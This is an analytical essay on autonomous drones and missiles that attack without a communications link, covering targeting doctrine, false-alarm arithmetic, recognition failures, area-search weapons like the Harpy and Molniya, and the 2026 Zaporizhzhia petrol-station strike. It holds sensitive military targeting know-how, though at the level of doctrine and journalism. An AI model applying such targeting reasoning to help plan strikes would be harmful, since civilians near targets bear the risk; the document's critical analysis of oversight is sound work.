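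In their joint targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) sort targets by when staff identify them. Planned targets are known to exist and already have an attack planned against them. Targets of opportunity meet the commander's criteria, but staff did not select them for action in the current planning cycle. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-60* (2023) similarly uses the term for targets that staff identify during an operation.

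- **A known target that has moved.** Analysts photographed the launcher yesterday, and it has since driven away. Staff know what it is and may already have approved an attack, but somebody has to find it again and confirm that it is the same vehicle.
- **An expected type that nobody has located.** The commander expects launchers in a certain valley but does not know where they are. Staff can prepare an attack in advance and carry it out when one appears.
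- **An unexpected target.** A drone sent to look for launchers finds a column of fuel tankers. The tankers are on no list, so somebody has to work out what they are and whether attacking them would help.

The gap concerns the launchers in the valley. The Joint Chiefs call such a target "on-call" and count it as planned, even though the attack normally follows the faster process for targets of opportunity. A launcher can therefore be a planned target before anyone knows where it is. That makes sense when a crew will look at the launcher before firing. If a drone without a link attacks it, "planned" means only that people chose the type of target and the place to search.

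Staff have much less time to prepare a target of opportunity than a planned one. According to the U.S. Army, preparing a target can take weeks or months at a high-level headquarters, but minutes or hours in a front-line unit. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standard of care to both kinds of target, but accept that the faster process may produce a less detailed picture. The overall commander can also decide that a few especially urgent targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards friendly forces, are dangerous enough to justify the higher risk of acting on weaker information.

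### From detection to attack

American doctrine divides an attack on a target of opportunity into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps can overlap, and one armed aircraft can sometimes do most of them. People do part of the work in each step, and software would have to do that part if the link failed.

**Find.** An operator watching the video notices a long truck with tubes on its back. The team can pursue it, pass it to the slower planning process, keep watching, discard it or add it to the no-strike list. Software needs a threshold for deciding when a shape is worth pursuing, and it must be able to return "unknown". A program that has to choose from a fixed list of vehicles will label a mobile crane that isn't on the list as the listed vehicle most like it.

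**Fix.** The team confirms what the truck is, measures its position and estimates how long it will stay there. If they are unsure, they can send another aircraft, check for radio signals or ask troops nearby. A drone without communications has only its sensors and the information loaded before take-off.

**Track.** Somebody keeps the truck in view. If they lose it, they have to repeat the fix and perhaps the search. Tracking is the easiest step to automate, and target-lock software already does it over short distances.

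**Target.** The team decides whether and how to attack. They run the same legal, no-strike and civilian-harm checks as for a planned strike, choose a weapon and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest step. A drone can carry a copy of every list and map, but the copy is only as recent as the last update. If a friendly patrol enters the area 20 minutes after the link fails, the drone's map will not show it.

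**Engage.** Somebody confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to attack, which the operator has to receive and understand. Without a link the order can't get through, so people would have to give permission before launch.

**Assess.** Staff look at the result and decide whether to attack again. A drone that explodes on impact cannot assess its own strike. A second drone might attack the burning wreck if its software cannot tell a destroyed launcher from a working one.

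Air Force doctrine also gives crews less authority over targets that nobody specified in advance. For a strike in the day's orders, the commander normally delegates the authority to attack to the weapon's operators. If the target was not in the orders, the crew may need clearance from someone else, such as a controller on the ground or in a command aircraft.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reasonably point to exceptions. Commanders may authorise crews in advance to release a weapon if the target meets set criteria. The Air Force also wants its people to act on the commander's intent when they are cut off from headquarters. NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for attacks that have to happen too quickly for any formal targeting process, although the law and the rules of engagement still apply. If a crew can attack under written criteria without calling headquarters, it is fair to ask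 why software could not follow the same criteria. The answer depends on whether a sensor can measure what the criteria require.

### Recognition and judgement

The U.S. Army makes two separate checks on a target. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, including what the target is, where it is and what it does. Validation tests whether attacking it would meet the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A program that recognises a launcher has done only part of the vetting and has not validated the target.

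The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whose side the vehicle is on, what type it is and, where possible, what its crew intends to do. Camera software is best at recognising the type. The side is harder to determine because mud or a net can hide the markings, and both sides may use the same design. Staff infer intent from clues such as whether the vehicle is moving towards friendly troops, which software can measure only if it has those troops' positions.

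Even if the software correctly identifies a vehicle as an enemy launcher, somebody still has to judge whether the enemy is using it. It might be burned out or abandoned, or friendly troops might have captured it and be towing it away. Attacking a wreck wastes a weapon, but attacking a captured launcher could kill friendly soldiers.

The system must also judge who is near the target. Software can count the people it detects, but the small model in the Maryland trial missed the person in most pictures. Better software will miss fewer people in the open, but a camera cannot see someone hidden inside a cab or under a roof. The software may also be unable to tell whether three people beside the launcher are its crew or farmers waiting for it to move off the road.

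Whether the attack is worth the harm depends on facts the picture doesn't show. A launcher about to fire at a city justifies more risk to bystanders than one on its way to a repair yard. Air Force staff are supposed to weigh the risk to civilians against the danger of leaving the target alone and the loss from diverting a weapon from another mission. Programmers could turn these considerations into scores, but people would have to set the scores before launch, when they could only guess at the situation.

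The law does not provide a simple formula either. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement and warns that calling something a target does not make an attack on it lawful. Under NATO's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post but still treats patients keeps its protected status, but the United States rejected that passage, arguing that military use removes the protection even if the hospital goes on treating patients. Germany objected to a different passage, on whether buildings with both military and civilian uses are always military objectives. Staff can take a hard case to a lawyer, but an unmanned aircraft without communications must have one answer programmed into its software before takeoff.

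People may also try to surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a small Pioneer drone that was directing gunfire for an American battleship. The soldiers knew that a person was probably watching, and the sailors who saw the video understood the gesture. Without the link, the gesture would have worked only if the drone's software could recognise it, and people do not all signal surrender in the same way.

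A cautious rule can replace some of this judgement. For example, a drone could abandon an attack whenever it detects anyone within 200 metres, without having to work out who the person is or whether destroying the launcher would justify the harm. The drone would pass up many lawful targets, and an enemy who learned of the rule could park launchers next to people. The rule would also fail whenever the software missed somebody. But it would be safer than a program that weighed the harm incorrectly.

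Some researchers object to treating the final decision as the only place for human judgement. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a summary from the American non-profit research organisation CNA, points out that people also exercise control through planning, training, testing and rules of engagement. This is why a cautious rule written in advance has value. CNA nevertheless recommends keeping artificial intelligence out of "signature strikes", in which the attacker does not know who the targets are and relies on behaviour that looks like fighting. A missile launcher is much easier to recognise than a fighter, since two men carrying a long object to a truck could be loading a rocket or a drainpipe.

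Recognising an object correctly may do little to establish whether it should be attacked. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people, and that an examination of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target with artificial intelligence. LB.ua does not report what the drone's software was looking for. Even if the software recognised the petrol station correctly, it would still have needed to establish whether the station was supplying an army and who was filling up there.

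### A scenario from West Point

A drone that can recognise targets but not judge them can still be useful if it brings its findings back to people. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett imagines a ground unit ordered to find and destroy certain enemy systems. Planners have ranked the systems by importance and marked the areas where they expect to find them. The unit launches small drones, but enemy jamming soon cuts off their communications.

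Corbett proposes giving the drones a version of commander's intent, the short statement of aims that lets soldiers carry on when they lose contact with headquarters. Before launch, the unit loads a few key tasks for the drones to follow if the link fails. The drones then fly to the marked areas in sequence and compare their camera images with the list. If they have also lost GPS, they navigate with inertial sensors and by mapping their surroundings.

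When a drone finds a match, it estimates the object's coordinates from its own position, its height and the angle of the camera. Over flat ground, the horizontal distance to the object is *h*/tan *θ*, where *h* is the drone's height and *θ* is the camera's angle below the horizon. At 100 metres and 20 degrees, that is about 275 metres. A one-degree error in the angle changes this distance by about 15 metres, in addition to any error in the drone's position.

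The drone then flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator until the link returns. It transmits the target's coordinates, which the unit can pass to its artillery. In this scenario the software finds and locates the target, but the drone does not have to attack anything and people still decide whether to fire.

Corbett believes the individual technologies exist but no single military system combines them all. The return flight is also a serious weakness against moving targets. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to travel ten kilometres back into contact, and by then a launcher may be several kilometres away. The method suits dug-in guns and supply dumps much better than the launchers a commander may most want to destroy.

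A commander who kept losing launchers in this way would be tempted to let the drones attack. Corbett's drones may carry weapons, and he acknowledges that destroying a listed target could be one of the key tasks. A drone would need the same navigation and recognition software to attack as to scout. Adding the attack to its tasks would make it a weapon that searches for targets by type and remove the human check between recognition and attack.

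He argues that specific, limited tasks can keep people in the process. That works only if the drone sends a picture with the coordinates and the artillery officer examines the picture. In their review of software that advises commanders, Wood and colleagues list the concern that it can worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and action bias, a preference for acting over waiting.

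### Why most of the alarms can be wrong

The proportion of identifications that are correct depends on how rare the target is as well as on how good the software is. Suppose drones examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers, and the software detects 95% of the launchers but mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for launchers. On average, it correctly identifies 9.5 launchers and misidentifies 19.8 other vehicles, so only about a third of the vehicles it identifies as launchers are launchers.

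More generally, if a share *p* of the vehicles are launchers, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of identifications that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, non-targets far outnumber targets, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

The table shows how the result changes. The second sensor, perhaps an infrared camera or a radar, confirms 90% of the launchers that the first detected. If its errors are independent, it also wrongly confirms 10% of the first sensor's false alarms.

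| Case | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicles, 10 launchers | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Smaller area: 100 vehicles, 5 launchers | 4.75 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 1,000 vehicles, independent second sensor | 8.55 | 1.98 | 81% |
| 1,000 vehicles, second sensor confirms half the false alarms | 8.55 | 9.9 | 46% |
| Smaller area and independent second sensor | 4.28 | 0.19 | 96% |
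| 1,000 vehicles at first, after 9 launchers have gone | 0.95 | 19.8 | 5% |

The smaller area helps because planners have used intelligence to choose a place where launchers are more common. A smaller area chosen at random would lead to fewer mistakes in total, but the share of correct identifications would still be 32%. With 100 vehicles, it would contain one launcher on average, and the software would produce 0.95 correct identifications and 1.98 false ones. However, the drones will miss the five launchers outside the area the planners chose.

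A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. A camera may mistake a timber lorry for a launcher because both are long and have cylinders on the back. An infrared camera records a similar outline and may make the same mistake. A receiver designed to detect the launcher's radio or radar signals is less likely to make that mistake, but it will miss a launcher that isn't transmitting.

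The last row is the most troubling for a weapon used throughout a campaign. The software is as good as before, but most of the launchers have been destroyed or have left, so it now raises about 20 false alarms for each real launcher it finds. A unit that judged the software by its first-week results would, by the fourth week, greatly overestimate the share of its alarms that were real.

In Corbett's scenario, the drones in the first row would bring back about 29 reports. An officer could look through the pictures in a few minutes and reject most of the timber lorries. If the drones attacked every match instead, about 20 of their 29 targets would be the wrong vehicles. The harm would depend on whether those were army or civilian trucks.

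### Test images and the battlefield

Detecting 95% of launchers with 2% false alarms would be a good result in combat. Armed forces publish few detailed tests, and several of the best-known figures are from 2021 to 2024. These figures are a poor guide to the latest software, but they show how quickly accuracy can fall when conditions change.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental program trained to recognise a missile viewed at an angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, taken from almost directly above several missiles, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its reported confidence was about 90%. Requiring high confidence before a drone attacks can therefore fail as a safeguard when the images differ from those used to train the software.

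Snow can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the American 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven targeting software alone. On a snowy day, the software's rate fell to about 30%.

Crews also change the appearance of their equipment. From 2023, Russian airmen laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Russian tank crews have welded large metal sheds over their vehicles to protect against drones. Software trained on photographs of ordinary tanks is unlikely to label one of these sheds a tank, although a soldier who has heard about them can recognise one immediately.

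Part of the problem is the images that developers use. Much research on recognising vehicles by radar relies on MSTAR, a public collection that the American military made in the 1990s. Programs routinely score above 99% on its standard test of ten vehicle types. But the vehicles stood in only a few places, and researchers have found that software can partly guess a vehicle's type from the ground around it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a newer Chinese collection, has more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types in more varied scenes. This makes it a harder and more useful test, but researchers still arranged the vehicles for the images, and nobody was trying to hide them.

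A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing what the developers counted. Many tests report errors per picture, but a drone may photograph the same lorry 50 times as it flies past. If each picture had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 pictures would be 64%. Requiring the same result in several pictures would reduce this, but the same mistake can recur across pictures, as it can with missed detections.

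Reports from the front in 2026 give little basis for a better estimate. According to LB.ua, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that the Bumblebee drone can pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot. The article gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Wood and colleagues argue that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends more on the setting and the limits on its use than on the system itself. A commander can therefore learn little from a test in open desert about using the same drone near a town.

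Decoys are even harder, because the software can recognise the shape correctly and still misidentify the object. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones saw the copies and reported their positions. Suppose the enemy in the earlier illustration adds 20 decoys, and the software accepts them as readily as real launchers. It then makes another 19 false identifications, and the share of identifications that are correct drops from about a third to a fifth. An infrared camera may show that a decoy has no warm engine, unless the decoy contains a heater.

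The wooden launchers presumably fooled people as well as machines, so decoys can work even when the drone has a working link. But an analyst with doubts can check older pictures to see whether the launcher ever moves, look for tyre tracks or ask for another flight. A drone without a link has no older pictures on its first pass unless somebody loaded them before take-off.

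## Weapons sent to an area to find a kind of target

A drone sent to an area to attack whatever matches its list of targets is an area-search weapon. People choose the area, the time and the kind of object before launch, as they would for a pre-programmed strike. The software then chooses the particular object, which nobody has seen. The mission therefore doesn't fit the category of pre-programmed strikes or that of attacks on targets of opportunity.

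Scharre's three rules for an aircraft that has lost contact don't fit area-search weapons well. The rules are meant for accidental loss of a link, but some of these weapons never have one. The rules also distinguish targets that people approved beforehand from new ones, whereas people approve only a description of the target for an area-search weapon. How far that approval determines what the weapon hits depends on how many objects in the area match the description, who owns them and how long the weapon can search.

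### Radars

The Harpy is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, and when it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, it dives at the source and explodes. It matches signals in the same way as a responsive jammer. Israel has sold the Harpy to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

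Aircrews have long fired missiles that home on radars, usually at radars they have already detected. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, the standard American missile of this type. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while a Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours and cover some 500 kilometres. The people who launch a Harpy need not know whether there are any radars in the area. Scharre and Horowitz therefore count the Harpy as fully autonomous and the HARM as semi-autonomous, although the Harpy does not depend on modern artificial intelligence.

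A radar crew can often escape a HARM by switching off their radar until the missile has passed. A weapon that searches for hours is harder to escape this way, because keeping the radar off for that long leaves the sky unguarded.

An air-defence radar is among the most distinctive targets, and few civilians own anything similar. As with jamming, the main danger is mistaking a friendly radar for an enemy one. On 24 March 2003, an American F-16 pilot over Iraq fired a HARM at a radar that seemed to be tracking his aircraft. The missile damaged the radar, which belonged to an American Patriot air-defence battery, but hurt no one. A person made the decision to fire, so human approval does not remove this danger when the person has little information beyond the signal.

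The Harpy also has no way to detect bystanders. Its receiver picks up the same signal from a radar in a schoolyard as from one in a desert, so its operators can protect bystanders only through the area and hours they choose. The same company later built the Harop, which has a camera and a communications link so that an operator can look at the target and call off the attack, but jamming the link can prevent this.

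### Ships

Ships move, so a long-range anti-ship missile usually has to search for its target at the end of its flight. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk that flew to where a ship was expected to be and then searched for the ship with radar. The Navy withdrew the missile in the early 1990s without having fired it in combat. According to Scharre's book, officers had little confidence that it would find the right ship.

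Newer missiles can compare more of a ship's features with a stored description. John Markoff described one test in The New York Times in 2014. An American bomber launched an experimental missile off southern California, and the missile broke contact with its operators halfway to the target. It then chose one of three ships, an unmanned freighter about 80 metres long, and hit it. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous because people were involved enough in choosing the target.

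Whether that is right depends on what the operators had chosen. If they picked a particular ship and the missile found it again among nearby ships, the strike resembles one with target lock. If the missile would have struck any ship of a certain type, it was an area-search weapon. Officials and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would not explain how the missile selected its target, so outsiders couldn't tell which it was.

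Software can identify targets more easily at sea in some ways, because there are few other objects to mistake for a target and a destroyer differs from a tanker in shape and in the radars it uses. Most large merchant ships also broadcast their name and position by radio, though crews can switch the transmitter off and a warship can send false data. But a weapon that picks the wrong target can hit a ferry with hundreds of people on board.

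A missile may also home on a ship that its operators did not know was there. In December 1988, during a US Navy exercise off Hawaii, a Harpoon missile hit the *Jagvivek*, an Indian merchant ship that had strayed into the test area, instead of its intended target. The missile carried a dummy warhead, but the impact killed a crew member. The Navy had warned shipping to stay away, but the *Jagvivek* had left port before it received the warning.

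### Vehicles and buildings

Of the three weapons, a camera-guided drone on land has the hardest search, because civilians own most of the objects it passes. The table compares typical uses of each weapon, and particular cases can be better or worse.

| Weapon | What it looks for | What it may hit by mistake | Civilians likely to be near | Typical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking drone such as the Harpy | Signals of a known type of radar | A friendly or neutral radar of the same type | Few in open country, many if the radar is in a town | Hours, over hundreds of kilometres |
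| Anti-ship missile | The shape, signals or heat of a ship | A merchant ship, or a warship of another country | Few on the open sea, many near a port or strait | Minutes, around an expected position |
| Camera-guided drone | The appearance of a vehicle or building | A similar civilian vehicle or building | Usually some, often many | From seconds to perhaps an hour |

A small search area can be more dangerous than a large one. Suppose a Harpy can detect radars up to ten kilometres to either side of a 500-kilometre path, so that it searches 10,000 square kilometres. A camera drone that recognises vehicles up to 200 metres to either side of a 50-kilometre road searches only 20 square kilometres. But the Harpy may come across no other radar like its target, while the camera drone passes 250 vehicles if the road has five per kilometre.

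The number matters because a drone that explodes on impact attacks the first object that its software accepts. If it passes *n* other vehicles before it reaches a real target, and the software wrongly accepts a share *f* of them, the chance that it gets as far as the target is

(1 − *f*)^*n*,

provided the mistakes are independent. With the 2% error rate used earlier for missile launchers, the chance is 82% after 10 vehicles, 36% after 50 and less than 1% after 250. Planners can therefore reduce mistakes by shortening the search, even if they can't improve the software. They can do so only if they already know roughly where the target is, and the less they know, the more useful an area-search weapon becomes to them.

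### Libya, 2020

The best-known early claim that a camera-guided drone had hunted people by itself comes from Libya. The panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo for the UN Security Council published its final report in March 2021. The panel wrote that armed drones and autonomous weapons "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from the Tripoli area in 2020. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with several rotors and an explosive charge, as an example of the autonomous weapons, which it said "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

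The report does not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or anyone killed in that way, although many news stories presented it as the first time a machine had killed a person on its own. The word "remotely" suggests that operators controlled at least some of the attacks. The panel's published photographs of a Kargu-2 in Libya show that somebody had sent the drone there, but not how it selected its targets.

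The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and it had earlier advertised the drone as able to attack autonomously. The evidence is strong enough to show that the drone was in Libya, but not to establish what its software did there.

### The V2U

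The evidence for Russia's V2U is stronger because investigators could check which parts it had and which it lacked. The control equipment mentioned earlier was missing, and Bondar reports that Ukrainian analysts found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in camera images. She also describes V2Us flying in groups and apparently using visual markings to coordinate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates the drone's first combat use to February 2025.

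Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and the caution is reasonable because lists of parts need interpretation. For example, International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* repeats a list from Ukrainian intelligence that includes an Intel wireless adapter. Such adapters normally work only over short distances, so this does not contradict the finding that an operator could not control the drone, but the analysts had to judge what the adapter was for.

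What a drone hits can also be evidence of how it found its target. If a drone without a communications link hits a moving truck, it must have found the truck itself, since coordinates loaded before launch would have led it to an empty stretch of road. A hit on a building is less informative because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have done the same.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

By the summer of 2026, Russia was putting similar equipment into the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone that pilots normally fly by remote control. At the beginning of July, the Russian news site Life.ru (2026) relayed a complaint from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist then advising Ukraine's defence minister. He had examined a Molniya used in an attack and found that it carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. On 3 July he wrote that Russia had begun to use such drones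 in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quotes his warning that a drone detector "no longer saves you". These detectors pick up radio signals, and the new drones did not transmit any.

Three days later, a group of about six drones flew into the city. One of them descended towards the petrol station mentioned earlier, about 14 kilometres from the front line. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

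The most detailed account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times article of 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

The evidence for this comes from several drones, and it is easy to lose track of which piece came from which.

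| Evidence | Where it came from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No radio signals | The group of about six drones, including the one that killed | Nobody was steering by radio |
| No control antenna | Molniyas that investigators recovered in the city | Nobody could have steered by radio |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | Two drones that had failed to explode, which reporters photographed | The drones could run image-recognition software |
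| Stored pictures of the terrain | An unencrypted module that officials link to the 6 July attack | The drone could navigate by camera |
| Code naming kinds of target | The same module, according to officials | The software could choose what to hit |

Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product, which sells for a few hundred dollars. This does not establish what the computer was doing, and neither does the missing antenna. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without an antenna might simply have followed a programmed route. The terrain pictures would have been just as useful on such a flight.

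The claim that the software chose the target therefore depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian officials' description. It is also unclear how much of the physical evidence comes from the drone that caused the deaths. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that this drone's wreckage does not appear in The New York Times article, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the Nvidia computers were in the wreckage of other drones. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators read modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. All three summarise Kramer, so their differences add no new evidence.

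The drone's final seconds can't confirm what it was targeting, because it hit a wall before it reached any target. If it had flown past the pumps and struck a tank, its path would have supported the officials' reading of the code. That it was targeting the propane tanks remains a plausible inference.

### Was it the first?

Bondar told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's version of her statement includes the explicit condition that the findings are confirmed. The Insider and Tom's Hardware report without qualification that it was the first.

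Her claim is also narrower than many of the headlines, since it covers only civilians and only Russian drones. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Bondar wrote in a study from earlier in 2026 that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". "Casualties" can mean injuries, so this may be compatible with her claim, but the V2U casualties make it unwise to treat Zaporizhzhia as clearly the first case.

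Ukraine has tested weapons of this kind too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said no civilians had died in the tests. Such tests fit poorly with Ukraine's declared policy. In an article on a disputed report of a Ukrainian test, Small Wars Journal (2026) describes that policy as banning artificial intelligence from the final stage of an interception. Read literally, the ban would also rule out target lock, which Ukrainian pilots use every day.

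Later reporting has added little about the strike itself. Ukraine had shot down one of the new Molniyas by 9 July, which the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, announced as the first confirmed interception (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, 2026). On 4 September, the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported that Molniyas search for targets and attack them autonomously. Its source was again Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, so the report is neither an admission nor a denial by the Russian government.

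### A planned strike or an opportunistic one?

Kramer's article says the operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* relies on the same investigation but says they sent it to an area without designating a target. The two descriptions lead to different answers.

If the target was the petrol station, people chose it before launch and the strike was pre-programmed. The software only had to decide which part of the site to hit. If the target was a propane tank, nobody had chosen that particular tank, and the drone was an area-search weapon searching a small area. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute gave Kramer a description that fits both readings: "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

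The published accounts do not give the distance from the programmed point at which the drone's software began looking for a target, so it is unclear what the drone would have done if it had seen a propane tank somewhere else. If the software began looking only within 200 metres, it would search about an eighth of a square kilometre, which might contain only the station and the buildings around it. If it began two kilometres away, the area would be a hundred times as large and could include other petrol stations and household gas tanks.

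On present evidence, the strike is best described as both, because people chose the place and software probably chose the target once the drone arrived. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon, in Hindustan Times's summary, as one whose user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The strike fits only part of that definition, since the operators may not have known which tank the drone would hit but knew roughly where and when it would attack.

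The label explains only part of why people died, because a human decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and local officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing the drones on pumps and propane tanks as well as on military recruitment centres. Software that recognised the propane tanks perfectly would have made the attack more effective, and exploding tanks might well have killed more people.

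The immediate cause was that the drone flew into a building. A drone on a fixed route could have done the same. A pilot with a working video feed might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away, though a pilot willing to attack a petrol station in a city might not have cared about harming them.

Weapons with artificial intelligence can use a camera to examine a scene just before impact, which an unguided bomb cannot do. Some experts argue that armies should eventually have to use such weapons for this reason. However, the camera can protect people only if the software also contains a rule for breaking off the attack, and the published descriptions of the Molniya's code cover its intended targets rather than any such rule.

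Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have since tried to confuse the software by hanging anti-drone netting over roughly 240 miles of road and propping plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks. The sheets may hide a tank as tyres hid the outline of a bomber. But a drone that fails to recognise the tank will still be over a city with its warhead, and people there can't control where it goes next.

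### Following roads and railways

Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, described a much wider search on 29 October. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) quotes him as saying that dozens of these Molniyas attack every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. He said a drone can fly along a road, examine whatever comes into view and pick out a truck or a fuel tanker. In an interview with Novyny.LIVE (2026), another Ukrainian outlet, he described drones that could find a railway line, follow it to a train and attack the locomotive, and others that could look for warehouses.

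If Beskrestnov is right, these are fully area-search weapons, because nobody has chosen the truck or even a place as definite as a petrol station. But he gave no error rates, and in both reports he mixes attacks that Ukraine has recorded with tasks that a drone could perform. Footage or wreckage from hits on moving trucks would be much better evidence than another drone found without an antenna.

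The examples also differ in how well a description can separate military from civilian targets. A locomotive is large, has a distinctive shape and can't leave the rails, so software should find it fairly reliably. But the same locomotive may pull either ammunition or passengers. For warehouses, Beskrestnov said that the software may rely on the building's appearance and trucks parked nearby. Both an army depot and a supermarket's distribution centre fit that description, and better image recognition would not distinguish them.

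## Why the two kinds of strike differ in their need for oversight

Suppose one drone flies to a warehouse whose coordinates planners loaded before launch, while another searches an industrial district for anything that looks like an army depot. Neither has a link, and both carry the same warhead. Many people would accept the flight to known coordinates and object to the search. Their argument has five premises:

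1. An attack needs a judgement about this particular target and the people near it.
2. In a pre-programmed strike, a person has made that judgement before launch, and it ages slowly.
3. For a target of opportunity, nobody has made it.
4. Present machines cannot make it reliably.
5. Without a link, no person can make it in time.

Therefore a strike on a target of opportunity without a link lacks a judgement it needs.

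The judgement includes recognising the target and deciding whether attacking it would be lawful and worth the harm. It could come from a person before launch, or from the software or a person during the flight. Premises 3, 4 and 5 rule out these three options in turn, so the conclusion follows if premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 are true. Premise 2 is why the same objection does not apply to a planned strike.

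### Approving a kind of target in advance

A commander who approves a kind of target in a bounded area may already have exercised enough judgment. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a view close to this in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He argues that the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians applies to the people who attack, not to their weapons. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a farmer either. The people who use a weapon have to know what it does reliably, what it does badly and what it is likely to encounter where they send it.

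Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction machinery for tanks. In his view, sending it to an area that contains bulldozers may be unlawful, but it may also be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available and the danger to civilians is not excessive.

Wood also imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff and an office building next door. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He assumes that the headquarters is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. He concludes that the attacker may use the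 drone, and that using the bomb would be illegal because it would kill more civilians for the same result.

If the numbers are right, this is a good argument for the drone. But people chose the headquarters, knowing roughly how many civilians worked there and what stood next to it, and left the software only to choose among those inside. The example doesn't support sending a drone to look for headquarters that nobody has found. Three to five mistaken killings among five to ten civilians is an error rate of roughly half, so if the drone entered the office building by mistake, the same rate among a few dozen workers would mean a dozen or more deaths. Wood's case therefore depends on keeping the drone inside the chosen building, and he warns that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place could gravely endanger a large area.

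Scharre points out that people who approve only a kind of target cannot judge the harm from each particular attack. Someone who fires a missile at a known radar can consider whether that radar stands in a town, but someone who sends a weapon to search for radars can judge only the likely harm from attacking radars in that area.

A commander who approves strikes as a group may approve one that anyone would refuse on its own. Suppose a district has ten launchers, nine in empty country and one beside a clinic, where a strike would kill 30 people. The commander would expect an average of three civilian deaths per launcher, which may seem acceptable. An officer who saw each launcher would refuse only the strike beside the clinic, which would save 30 people but leave one launcher intact.

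Advance approval is enough when the targets and their surroundings are so alike that looking at each one would not change the decision whether to strike. This may be true of radars in a desert, but it is rarely true of trucks on a road that civilians also use.

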